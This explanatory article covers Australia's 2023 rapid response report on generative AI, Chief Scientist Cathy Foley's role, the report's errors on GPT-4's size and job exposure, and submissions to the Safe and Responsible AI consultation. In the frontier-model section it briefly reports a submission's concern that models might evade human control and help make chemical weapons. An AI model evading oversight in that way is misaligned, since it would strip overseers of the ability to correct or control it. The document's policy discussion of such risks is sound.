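# Cathy Foley, the 2023 Rapid Response Report on Generative AI and Australia's Safe and Responsible AI Consultation

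## What was the rapid response report, and what was Cathy Foley's part in it?

The *Rapid Response Information Report: Generative AI* is a 29-page review of evidence that a group of academics wrote for the Australian Government in early 2023. The government published it on 1 June 2023, together with a discussion paper on how Australia might regulate AI. It covers generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. The authors concentrated on two kinds of model. Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. "Multimodal foundation models" (MFMs), the authors' term, are large general models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images.

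Cathy Foley, a physicist, was Australia's Chief Scientist, the government's independent science adviser, from January 2021 to December 2024. She predicted the rapid response report, sat on the council that commissioned it and headed the office that published it. She was not one of its lead authors, although people often credit it to her, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Chief Scientist's views.

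### Davos, January 2023

The American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, talk about technology had moved from cryptocurrency to generative AI, according to Axios' *ChatGPT is the talk of Davos* (2023). Foley had gone there to speak on panels about quantum technology, gender parity in science, climate change and bushfires. On 30 January, the Australian Financial Review published her remarks on AI in van Leeuwen's *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly* (2023).

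Foley said the private sector had brought out a technology that people took up very fast, and "we haven't been ready for it". Public Spectrum's *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT*, an edited version of the newspaper's story, has the fullest record of her comments. She expected the government to ask her office for a report on AI. She said the government would put a question to her, she would find "the best and brightest" researchers to answer it in about 1,500 words, and ministers would then do what they wanted with the answer.

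Foley was not especially alarmed, and thought the government could manage the policy problems because Australia already had an eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms, and a report by the Human Rights Commissioner on AI ethics. Her one concrete proposal was that technology companies give their research a "parallel path", on which people outside the project ask how to make the work safe and where its limits should lie. She compared these people to a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses in somebody else's plan. She thought the researchers themselves were too excited to do this well.

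Her forecast was close. The request came within weeks, but the minister addressed it to a council she served on, and the answer was much longer than 1,500 words.

### The council and its rapid reports

That council was the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which advises the prime minister and other ministers on science and technology. The terms of reference of the National Science and Technology Council (2018) make the prime minister its chair, the science minister its deputy chair and the Chief Scientist its executive officer. The other members are the chief executive of CSIRO, the national science agency, and six to eight scientific experts.

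In March 2023 Anthony Albanese chaired the council, and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, was deputy chair. In *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, Brookes named the council's six experts at the time, including the astronomer Brian Schmidt, the surgeon Fiona Wood and the mathematician Cheryl Praeger. The member whose work was closest to AI was Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had worked at the chipmaker Intel and directed the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University.

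A rapid response report is a peer-reviewed synthesis of evidence that typically contains no recommendations. The council meets only a few times a year, which is too slow for a minister with an urgent question. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist, the council introduced rapid response reports when it revised its terms of reference, to give ministers timely answers to specific questions. An earlier report, from 2021, covered the skills that Australia's space industry would need and how universities and vocational colleges could supply them.

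According to Foley's *Activity report of Australia's Chief Scientist 2021–2024* (2025), the council sent the government separate advice with each report it delivered during her term. That advice could include recommendations, so the 29-page generative AI report is the wrong place to look for what the council, or Foley as its executive officer, wanted the government to do. The activity report's list of publications includes the generative AI report but no accompanying advice on generative AI.

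### From request to release

Husic made his request in February 2023 but did not announce it. He revealed it while taking questions at the National Press Club of Australia, whose *Believing in science and acting on science* (2023) dates his address to 22 March. When Paul Karp of The Guardian asked what the government was doing about the harmful implications of AI, Husic said that he had "quietly, about a month ago" asked the council to look into generative AI (*Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*). He added that Bell was heading the work, that other experts would review it, and that he expected the result shortly.

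Husic described the task broadly: how the technology had reached this point, how it would evolve, what it implied and how governments should respond. The formal brief was narrower. Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI*, set out to answer two questions:

- What opportunities and risks would the use of LLMs and MFMs bring over the next two, five and ten years?
- What strategies had other advanced economies adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT to deal with the opportunities and effects of AI?

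Nothing in either question asks what Australia should do. The second comes nearest, but it calls for examples from abroad.

The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) organised the work and brought in experts from three of its member academies: the Academy of the Humanities, the Academy of Science and the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). Professors Bell, Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology, Julian Thomas of RMIT University and Shazia Sadiq of the University of Queensland led the writing.

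Another 24 experts contributed to the report and seven peer reviewers checked it, according to Dela Cruz (2023) in *Generative AI*, an announcement by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. Burgess and Thomas were both directors of that centre, and Dela Cruz lists nine of its researchers among the 31 contributors and reviewers. She does not separate contributors from reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the nine reviewed work led by their own directors. Some overlap is hard to avoid when a small country has to assemble more than 30 specialists in a few weeks.

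Bell's position was also unusual, because she was a member of the council that commissioned the report and then led the team that wrote it. ACOLA called the report independent in a statement that ATSE republished as *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023). That is a fair description of the report's relation to the government, but less so of its relation to the council.

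The authors finished the report on 24 March, two days after Husic appeared at the Press Club and about a month after he requested it. ACOLA's *Rapid Response Information Report*, a web summary of the text, mentions OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March and the Chinese company Baidu's release of Ernie Bot on 16 March, so the authors were still adding material in the last ten days.

Albanese chaired the council's meeting in Canberra on 29 March. The communiqué of the National Science and Technology Council (2023) records that Bell presented the findings. She covered recent developments, business models, ethics and the lack of openness about where the models' data came from. The members then discussed productivity, jobs, misinformation and regulation. Foley also spoke, but about the revision of Australia's national research priorities and the council's work plan.

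The government did not publish the report until 1 June, almost ten weeks after the authors had finished it. Husic gave no reason for the wait in *Safe and responsible AI*, the statement that accompanied the release. He presented the report as a scientific basis for the discussion that the government was opening that day with its own paper on regulation. The most likely explanation, inferred from the timing, is that the department needed until June to finish its discussion paper and the government preferred to publish the two together, though Husic did not say so.

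### Why "Foley's report" is a loose label

People began crediting Foley with the report on the day it was released. The opposition Coalition welcomed "the Chief Scientists' Rapid Response Information Report" in *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023). Later that month, in *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, the presenter told Husic that Australia's chief scientist had led the report. Husic did not dispute this when he answered her question about disinformation. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety also wrote of "a report by Australia's Chief Scientist".

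Library records also differ on who wrote the report. The Australian National University, where Bell worked, catalogues it under the title *Generative AI* and lists the Office of the Chief Scientist as the author. VOCEDplus, a research database for tertiary education, lists Bell and colleagues as the authors and Australia's Chief Scientist as the publisher.

The VOCEDplus entry is correct. Readers could reasonably mistake the report for the Chief Scientist's opinion, because Foley's office released it and still hosts it on the Chief Scientist's website, and she sat on the council that commissioned it. Her activity report lists the generative AI paper among the work she delivered as the council's executive officer, so she claims to have managed it rather than written it. The published accounts don't cover how closely she managed it, including whether she helped to word the two questions or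 choose the authors.

A warning in the report about disinformation, for example, is the judgement of four professors and their contributors. It cannot be used as evidence of what Foley thought, and the disclaimer explicitly rules out that use. On 1 June, Husic called the report "the National Science and Technology Council's paper", which is safer than attributing it to Foley but leaves out the people who wrote it.

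### What Foley herself said about AI

Foley's views have to be drawn from her own few statements. After the Davos interview, the main one is *Building trust in AI*, a short speech she gave by video on 2 October 2023 to a meeting of engineering academy presidents in Kyoto. She began by saying that she expected AI, combined with quantum technologies, to transform medicine, speed up scientific discovery and help develop materials for the energy transition. She also wanted "guardrails". She called misinformation and digital manipulation "a serious threat to social cohesion" and shared the public's worries about jobs, the arts and the robustness of democracy. She took no position on the size of the risk, saying only that people's estimates differ and that everyone agrees there is some.

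Foley argued that society will get the benefits of the technology only if the public trusts it, and that trust depends on three things. The first was diversity, because skewed data and biased algorithms give bad results. The second was privacy, because people learn by making mistakes and reflecting on them in private, which is harder when every digital footprint is permanent. The third was transparency, which lets people see what goes into a system and hold someone accountable for what comes out.

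On transparency, Foley said, "No one knows how ChatGPT works, but the inputs are known." This is hard to reconcile with the report her office had published four months earlier. Bell and colleagues had complained of a "paucity of information" about how companies developed and deployed such models, and much of that complaint would not have applied if the inputs had been known. Bell had also raised the transparency of data sources with the council in March, at a meeting Foley attended. Foley told her audience about the government's discussion paper and the large number of submissions to it, but she did not mention the rapid response report or propose any particular law or regulator.

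The rest of her record in office contains little about AI. Foley spoke at more than 300 events during her term, but of the published speeches listed in her activity report, only the Kyoto one has AI in its title. Five titles from 2023 alone concern quantum technology, which was plainly her main cause. She led the development of the National Quantum Strategy and ran nine workshops to bring quantum researchers together with industry. AI was on the agenda in 2024 when she met the chief science advisers of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand in Ottawa, but the activity report doesn't include what she said about it. In her foreword, which her office published in March 2025, she wrote that neither AI nor quantum had been in the public eye when she started in 2021, and that generative AI had since become "a common workplace tool".

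Foley joined the board of CSIRO for a three-year term on 3 January 2025 (CSIRO, 2025). In August 2025 the fellows of ATSE, one of the three academies behind the report, elected her as their next president (ATSE, 2025). These posts keep her close to science policy, but the announcements don't cover her opinions on AI. After leaving office, she also gave a long interview, *Turn science into value*, to the technology podcast The Business of Tech. It is about how Australia can build an economy on science as well as minerals, and the programme notes list AI alongside quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and clean technology.

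## What did the report say, and how has it held up?

Bell and colleagues described a technology that was spreading quickly, that a few foreign companies controlled, and that Australia had little capacity to build for itself. That description has held up well, but some of the details have not. The report gave a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI's chief executive had already denied, and it misdescribed the basis of its main figure on jobs.

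### How developers build the models, and where governments can act

The authors divided the life of a model into six stages to explain how developers build it and how people can control what it does. GPT-4 is a good illustration of the process. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet and from licensed sources. It then used "reinforcement learning from human feedback", in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. This fine-tuning took about six months, and some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*

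Developers continue to control their models after training. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited certain malicious uses of GPT-4, and the company monitored customers for violations. It also advised them to have people review the model's output or to avoid high-stakes uses.

Bell and colleagues pointed out that regulation can act at several layers of the "technology stack", meaning the hardware, models and applications that make up a finished product. For example, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Casetext added its own software to an LLM to reduce the risk that lawyers would get inaccurate details about a case. A government worried about invented cases could set requirements for the model, for the company that sells the tool or for the lawyer who relies on it. Australia has the most power over the last two, because the companies that build the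 largest models are overseas.

### The three categories of risk

The authors saw opportunities in healthcare, where LLMs and MFMs were already helping to analyse medical images and consolidate patient data, and in engineering, where they could evaluate and improve designs. They sorted the risks into three categories, which are easiest to understand with an example of each:

- **Technical system risks** come from the model itself. GPT-4 sometimes invented information, a fault that researchers call "hallucination".
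- **Contextual and social risks** depend on where people use the model. Aaron Kalb, a software executive, told Kahn that GPT-4 was probably fine for marketing copy that somebody would review, but relying on it could be dangerous where nobody could check every answer.
- **Systemic social and economic risks** affect whole industries or societies. The authors thought that the concentration of generative AI in a small number of companies and countries was a risk for Australia.

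The categories are useful because different people have to deal with each kind of risk. A developer can train a model to hallucinate less, and a hospital can decide not to use the model for diagnosis, but neither can do much about a few companies dominating the industry.

### Existential risk

Existential risk is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bell and colleagues mentioned it only briefly, saying that ChatGPT had amplified public and expert concern about it, and then warned about polarised debate. They did not assess whether the concern was justified, and critics raised this omission during the consultation.

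This can reasonably be defended, because the authors had about a month and, in early 2023, there was far more evidence of biased or false answers than of catastrophes. But the minister had asked about the next ten years, and there were already warnings to assess. Kahn had reported on 15 March that GPT-4 could help someone find ways to make improvised chemical weapons from household products. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told him that future models could have capabilities that would easily be very harmful.

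The delay in publication made the passage look more dated. On 30 May 2023, two days before the government released the report, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Australia's dependence on foreign models

Bell and colleagues judged Australia's core capacity in LLMs to be "relatively weak". The country depended on a few companies, most of them American, and was short of computing power and skilled people. Its main asset was its useful public datasets. The scale of investment elsewhere helps explain the gap. Microsoft alone put US$10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, according to ACOLA's summary.

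Later evidence supports the report on concentration. CSIRO counted at least 125 foundation models worldwide, with 73% from the United States and 15% from China, according to GovTech Review's *CSIRO report maps sovereign capability to build 'foundational' AI tech* (2024). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared what leading models knew about obscure subjects. Its opening examples are from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

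### What other governments were doing

The question about strategies abroad since ChatGPT's launch was hard to answer literally, because ChatGPT was less than four months old and most of the relevant policies predated it. The Rapid Response Report surveyed the European Union, Canada, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Singapore, whose approaches ranged from binding law to voluntary guidance.

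| Government | Position in March 2023 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act, a proposed law from 2021, was still under negotiation | The Act came into force in August 2024 |
| Canada | Parliament was considering an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| United States | Federal guidance was voluntary, including a risk management framework from January 2023 | President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
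| China | Binding rules covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | Rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | The government planned to have existing regulators apply shared principles | A white paper on 29 March 2023 kept this approach |
| Singapore | A governance framework and a testing toolkit were both voluntary | A voluntary framework for generative AI followed in May 2024 |

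Australia was at the voluntary end of this range. Bell and colleagues found that it relied largely on voluntary standards and on "technology-neutral" laws, such as privacy and consumer protection laws, which apply whatever technology a company uses.

The Rapid Response Report also warned that the EU's AI Act might exclude general models. This was a sensible concern about the original proposal, which based most duties on an AI system's intended purpose. An LLM can draft a letter or screen a job applicant, so it has no single intended purpose. But by December 2022, EU member states had already agreed on a negotiating position that extended some duties to general-purpose AI.

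The final Act does cover general-purpose models. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones in the EU have had to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The report said only that the Act might leave general-purpose models out, so it was not wrong, but an Australian official who took the warning as a forecast would have been misled.

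### The wrong size for GPT-4

The clearest error in the Rapid Response Report is about the size of GPT-4. The main text states that the model had 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, but a footnote states that the model's size was unknown.

The footnote was right. OpenAI left the model's size and details of its hardware, training data and training method out of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety. Kahn also reported that the company was keeping the size secret, nine days before the Rapid Response Report was finished.

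The 100 trillion figure was an old rumour. In August 2021 Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, as saying after talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. A month later the writer behind the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge turned the quote into an article, and later confessed to this in *GPT-4*. Other people then made charts comparing a tiny GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4, two of which drew about five million views on Twitter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had denied the number soon after the first article. Futurism reported that he called it "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview.

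OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so it is hard to know how large the error was. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make the report's figure about 55 times too high. At the end of 2024, Erdil still treated a model with 100 trillion parameters as hypothetical. He estimated that a company could serve one for about $3,000 per million output tokens, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4.

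The mistake barely affects the report's argument, because its points about risk and Australian capacity do not depend on how many parameters GPT-4 has. But the authors and seven peer reviewers all missed a contradiction between the text and its own footnote, which suggests the checking was hurried. The report's other figures are therefore worth verifying before use. Neither the Chief Scientist's web page for the report nor ACOLA's carries a correction notice.

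### The jobs figure

Bell and colleagues took their main employment figure from a paper by Eloundou and colleagues that was only days old. They correctly reported that 19% of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, but wrongly attributed this to the "known capabilities" of the models.

Eloundou and colleagues started with a database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 American occupations. Human annotators and GPT-4 itself judged whether each task was "exposed", meaning that access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needed for it by at least half. The share of workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed depends heavily on what technology one assumes:

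| Assumption | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Existing language and coding abilities, with no extra software | 3% |
| Current models plus the tools that people were expected to build on them | About 19% |
| Other generative models and complementary technologies as well | Up to 49% |

The figure for known capabilities was therefore 3%, less than a sixth of the number in the Australian report. The gap widened when the study appeared in *Science*. The abstract of that version of *GPTs are GPTs* puts the share of jobs at 1.8% for LLMs with simple interfaces, and at just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

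The 19% figure also describes the American workforce, which limits its use in Australia, where the mix of occupations is different. It is not an estimate of how many people will lose their jobs, because Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between tasks that AI helps a worker do and tasks that it takes over.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that better-paid jobs generally had higher exposure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) finds that exposure rises with pay up to the 80th to 90th percentiles, a group that includes programmers and engineers, where generative AI could do around half of the work. Exposure falls sharply among the highest earners, such as business executives and medical specialists. This refines the earlier finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because the Penn Wharton analysis uses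 exposure estimates from Eloundou's team.

### Was a ten-year forecast "almost impossible"?

The Rapid Response Report said it was "almost impossible" to forecast opportunities accurately over a decade, given the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and the lack of technical information. It described the known risks as clearer. In the shorter term, it expected effects on sectors from banking and finance to public services, education and the creative industries. That has proved right, but the prediction covered so much of the economy that it was very likely to be.

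The history of model sizes supports the report's caution about the longer term. The largest models grew from 117 million parameters to 175 billion in two years, and then to about 1.8 trillion with GPT-4. Erdil calculated that, on this trend, models with close to 10 trillion parameters should have existed by the end of 2024. He estimated that GPT-4o actually had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Demand had jumped after ChatGPT, and companies found it cheaper to serve smaller models trained on more data. Extending the trend in March 2023 would have given a forecast that was too high by a factor of 25 or more in less than two years.

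The lack of technical information is also still a problem. In April 2026 the leading closed laboratories did not disclose how many parameters their models had, so Li tried to estimate the numbers from outside. He wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 models of known size, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models recalled more obscure facts, and Li used this relationship to make his estimates, which have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. Several closed models were plausibly larger than the largest open one, which fits Erdil's prediction that models would not keep shrinking.

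Still, a forecast can be useful without being accurate in every detail. Erdil gave a probability of about 80% that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues gave a range of outcomes and stated the assumption behind each one. They also wrote, a day before the Australian authors finished, that current trends pointed to models that might be able to do any task people typically do at a computer. A government can plan around estimates like these, and a minister would have found them more helpful than a statement that accurate forecasting was almost impossible.

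### Are the models "not intelligent"?

Bell and colleagues also said that the models "are not intelligent". In early 2023, when many people were using a chatbot for the first time, this was useful as a warning against mistaking fluent text for human understanding. Test results alone cannot settle whether a machine that predicts text can understand anything, because that is also a philosophical question.

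It has not held up as a statement about what the models can do. GPT-4 was already doing very well on a simulated bar exam when the report was being written, although it scored poorly on Advanced Placement exams in English. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In April 2026 Li wrote that reasoning benchmarks were widely reported to be saturated, meaning that the best models scored too highly for the tests to separate them.

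Models' recall of obscure facts has improved more unevenly. Li asked successive models about a computer security contest at his old university. In May 2024 GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 of the real challenges. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the field and work of a computer scientist whose papers had only 10 to 50 citations. The report's warning about false answers has therefore held up better than its claim about intelligence.

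## What did the consultation ask, and how were the two papers received?

The consultation asked whether Australia needed further rules for AI and, if so, what kind. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened it on 1 June 2023 with a 42-page discussion paper and received more than 500 submissions. Most criticism targeted the discussion paper, especially its draft scheme for sorting uses of AI by risk. The rapid response report attracted much less comment, and several of the people who praised or used it had worked on it.

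### Twenty questions

The department wanted to find gaps in existing law and collect ideas for filling them. The Australian Government's discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), left out AI's effects on jobs and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses, but it covered AI with both civilian and military uses. According to Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions) Outlined in the Government's AI Report* (2023), any new measures were to reflect the need for appropriate safeguards, especially for high-risk uses, and for enough certainty for businesses to invest.

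The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI*, reproduced all 20 questions in its submission. They fall into six groups:

- **Question 1:** the definitions of AI and related terms
- **Questions 2–4:** risks that existing regulation misses, measures other than regulation, and coordination across government
- **Question 5:** ideas from other countries
- **Questions 6–11:** public and private uses, transparency, possible bans and public trust
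- **Questions 12–13:** the effect of bans on trade, and the systems that Australia would need for checking AI products
- **Questions 14–20:** a risk-based approach, in which a company's duties grow with the risk its AI poses

None of these questions is directly about whether Australia should pass a dedicated AI law. The closest is Question 8, on when "technology-specific solutions" work better than generic ones.

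Electronic Frontiers Australia objected to two of the questions. Question 11 asked how to increase trust "to encourage more people to use AI", which the group said assumed that more AI is good. Question 12 asked how banning activities such as social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens' behaviour, would affect the technology sector and exports. The group thought it amoral to weigh basic rights against trade. The first objection is fair, but the second is less so, because a government can ask how a ban would affect trade and still impose it, and question 10 had already asked which uses to ban.

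### The draft risk tiers

The department illustrated the risk-based approach with three tiers, which the law firm Mallesons summarised in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*:

| Tier | Impact | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor, and limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, chess programs, chatbots that direct customers to services | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training |
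| Medium | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | Initial credit checks on business loans, generative AI that assesses students, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management |
| High | Very high, and "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Surgical robots, self-driving cars that make decisions in real time | An impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, further risk management |

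Harm needs to meet only one of three conditions in the high-risk test: it must be systemic, irreversible or perpetual. A surgical robot's mistake may affect only one patient and so not be systemic, but it is irreversible if it kills or permanently disables that patient. A self-driving car crash can also be irreversible, and it may be systemic too, because every car in a fleet can run the same faulty software. "Perpetual" adds little, since it is hard to think of a perpetual harm that is not also irreversible.

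The test works less well when the harm is not a physical injury. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) gave the example of someone who wrongly loses a social security payment. The agency can restore the money, so the harm looks reversible, but by then the person may have missed rent and become homeless. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, also asked where a severe but brief harm would belong, since the low tier covered brief impacts. They noted that the department had labelled as medium-risk some systems that the EU would classify as high-risk.

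The tier descriptions also cover only the severity of an impact, although risk normally depends on its likelihood too. Read literally, they would keep a self-driving car in the top tier even if it crashed far less often than human drivers.

The department's scheme had no tier for uses dangerous enough to prohibit by law. Electronic Frontiers Australia and the policy group Reset.Tech Australia both wanted one, as in the EU's proposed AI Act. The department had invited suggestions for bans in question 10, so it had not ruled them out.

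### What the discussion paper took from the report

The law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) says the discussion paper "builds upon" the rapid response report. Among the consultation questions, number 19 shows this most clearly. It asks how a risk-based approach might apply to LLMs and "multimodal foundation models", the two kinds of model that Bell and colleagues had covered under the same names.

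The department's risk tiers draw less on the report. The report's three categories of risk fit them only loosely, although Mallesons wrote that the categories dovetail with the department's approach. Bell and colleagues sorted risks by where they come from, while the department sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. A false answer from a chatbot is a technical risk in both an advertising agency and a hospital, but the two uses could fall in different tiers. The dominance of a few foreign companies, which the report treated as a major risk, fits in no tier because no single use of AI causes it.

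This is partly because the report's brief did not call for a regulatory model. The department had to look elsewhere for one, and Mondaq's *Calculated risk* traces the department's "possible draft" to the EU's approach.

### Who took part

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a submission deadline of 26 July, then extended it to 4 August. It counted over 500 submissions, 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. Adding these figures would not give the number of participants, because the same person could attend a meeting and also write a submission.

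About 20% of submissions came from people writing in a personal capacity, the largest share of any group, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The department took this as a sign that citizens cared about the subject. But that was only about 100 people, and some of them had help. Good Ancestors Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, ran workshops across Australia and online to help people write submissions. One person who had worked on a response with a Melbourne AI safety group published it as *Submission to government* (2023), and wrote that the government seemed to underestimate existential risk. Organised submissions are normal in consultations, but they make the figures a poor guide to wider public opinion.

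### Would the tiers control the right risks?

Gradient Institute, a non-profit research institute, objected in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023) that the department would give each system a single risk level and apply a preset list of controls to every system at that level. One system can have a high risk of unfair discrimination and a low risk of spreading misinformation, and a control that helps with the first may do nothing about the second. The institute expected that some risks would go uncontrolled while businesses paid for measures that did not help. Developers might also alter their products to escape the legal definition of AI.

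The department suggested human oversight as a safeguard for medium- and high-risk systems, and self-driving cars were one of its examples. Weatherall and colleagues replied that waiting for a person to respond can make a self-driving car less safe, and that more rigorous testing would be a better safeguard.

According to Mallesons, the department saw sensitivity to context as a benefit of its approach. Context does help decide a system's tier. For example, a chatbot is low-risk when it directs customers to a company's services and medium-risk when it directs people to emergency services. But every system in a tier then gets the same list of controls, which was Gradient's complaint. A better defence of the approach is that it was only a possible draft, and a consultation is a good time to find a draft's faults.

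Gradient wanted existing regulators to deal with the risks of particular uses, with help from a new body of technical experts. ADM+S was more favourable and gave the risk-based approach "qualified support", because the approach could make developers deal with harms before they happened. But Weatherall and colleagues argued that a duty to assess risk achieves little unless companies face consequences for failing to act on it. In Australia, unlike in similar countries, some harms from AI had no legal remedy.

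They also worried about who would choose the tier. A company knows its own system best, but it has a reason to understate the risk. As a compromise, they proposed that regulations list some uses as higher-risk by default and let a company justify a lower rating in a written assessment, kept for a possible audit. This would be more flexible than a fixed list and harder to abuse than pure self-assessment.

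### Frontier models

Gradient's other criticism was that the department had overlooked the dangers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A system that only reads number plates cannot give bad medical advice, so rules about its use are enough. McCalman and colleagues argued that frontier models are different for three reasons:

1. They gain abilities as developers train them with more computing power, and some of those abilities may be dangerous.
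2. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear.
3. Testing before release may not find them all.

A dangerous ability could therefore reach the public inside a product that seemed harmless. McCalman and colleagues cited research suggesting that LLMs could already help people make chemical weapons and pandemic-class pathogens, but called the evidence that models might evade human control "theoretical". They wanted developers to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with medicines.

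The department had asked in question 19 how general-purpose models such as LLMs might fit into a risk-based approach, but its draft tiers classified uses rather than models. Weatherall and colleagues also doubted that the approach would transfer easily to the largest models, because nobody in the supply chain has enough information to deal with all the risks.

A more practical objection to Gradient's plan is that the leading developers were overseas, so Australian rules on training would not apply to them. McCalman and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing that Australia help write international standards and sponsor a United Nations resolution.

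The two critiques were not independent. Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, who had both contributed to the rapid response report, contributed to both critiques, and each submission referred readers to the other. Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas, two of the report's four lead authors, also contributed to the ADM+S submission, which included a warning that not every contributor agreed with every comment. Even so, supplying evidence to the government clearly did not commit these researchers to its regulatory scheme.

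### The argument over catastrophic risk

Good Ancestors Policy criticised both papers, which left it concerned that the government might be disregarding existential and catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit". It asked the government to acknowledge those risks, take part in international agreements, set up an Australian AI laboratory to build and assess safe models, and make people legally accountable for harm their AI causes.

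Good Ancestors also supported Australians for AI Safety, which published an open letter to Husic in July. In the Australians for AI Safety media release *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the group's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, accused the minister of dismissing such dangers as "darkly negative". Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, was disappointed that a 42-page discussion paper did not mention "the main thing people are talking about". The signatories wanted international agreements to take account of longer-term risks, and they sought more support for safety research in Australian universities.

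This criticism applies more strongly to the discussion paper. Bell and colleagues had at least mentioned existential risk, and they had less time. The department had until June, and its paper was meant to find gaps in regulation. A government that leaves a risk out of such a paper gives readers the impression that it does not take the risk seriously. It would therefore be a weak reply to say that question 2 invited people to name any risk that existing rules missed, and that national security was outside the paper's scope.

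Other campaigners thought there was already too much talk of catastrophe. Digital Rights Watch said in its submission that the government should not be distracted by "far-future hypothetical scenarios" when AI was already harming people. Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, summarised the group's view that both positive and negative AI hype serves the companies that stand to profit from it.

The two sides' positions overlapped. Good Ancestors also wanted action on misinformation and algorithmic bias, and Sadler asked only for AI safety to be "part of the mix". The two sides would still have competed for officials' time and research money, but some measures, such as making companies reveal more about their models, would help with both kinds of risk. Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University who signed the open letter, called transparency one of the main issues.

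### New laws, existing laws or voluntary codes

According to the interim response, almost all submitters wanted the government to act on AI's harms, and they broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. They disagreed about what should replace those commitments.

Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) made the most detailed case against leaving the rules to industry, based on Australia's experience with online platforms. The eSafety Commissioner had sent back online safety codes drafted by industry because they did not protect the community well enough, then accepted six revised codes and rejected two. Only eight platforms had signed the voluntary code on misinformation. In a poll of 1,502 adults, 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

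This evidence is about social media, so it does not prove that voluntary codes for AI would fail. But some of the same companies were leaders in AI, and Reset.Tech saw no reason to expect them to behave differently. Reset.Tech also praised the department's discussion paper for covering eight broad challenges and many areas of law, and called its risk assessment template "a good start".

Digital Rights Watch also distrusted self-regulation and wanted a ban on real-time facial recognition. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted binding rules too, but thought a new AI law was probably unnecessary. It preferred enforcing existing laws, strengthening the Privacy Act and giving people enforceable human rights.

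Its main example was Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. A royal commission published its findings on the scheme in July 2023, while the consultation was open. Robodebt was automated but did not use AI, so a law limited to AI would not have stopped it. ADM+S made the same point. This is a strong argument for general rules on automated decisions, but it does not show that those rules would be enough for frontier models.

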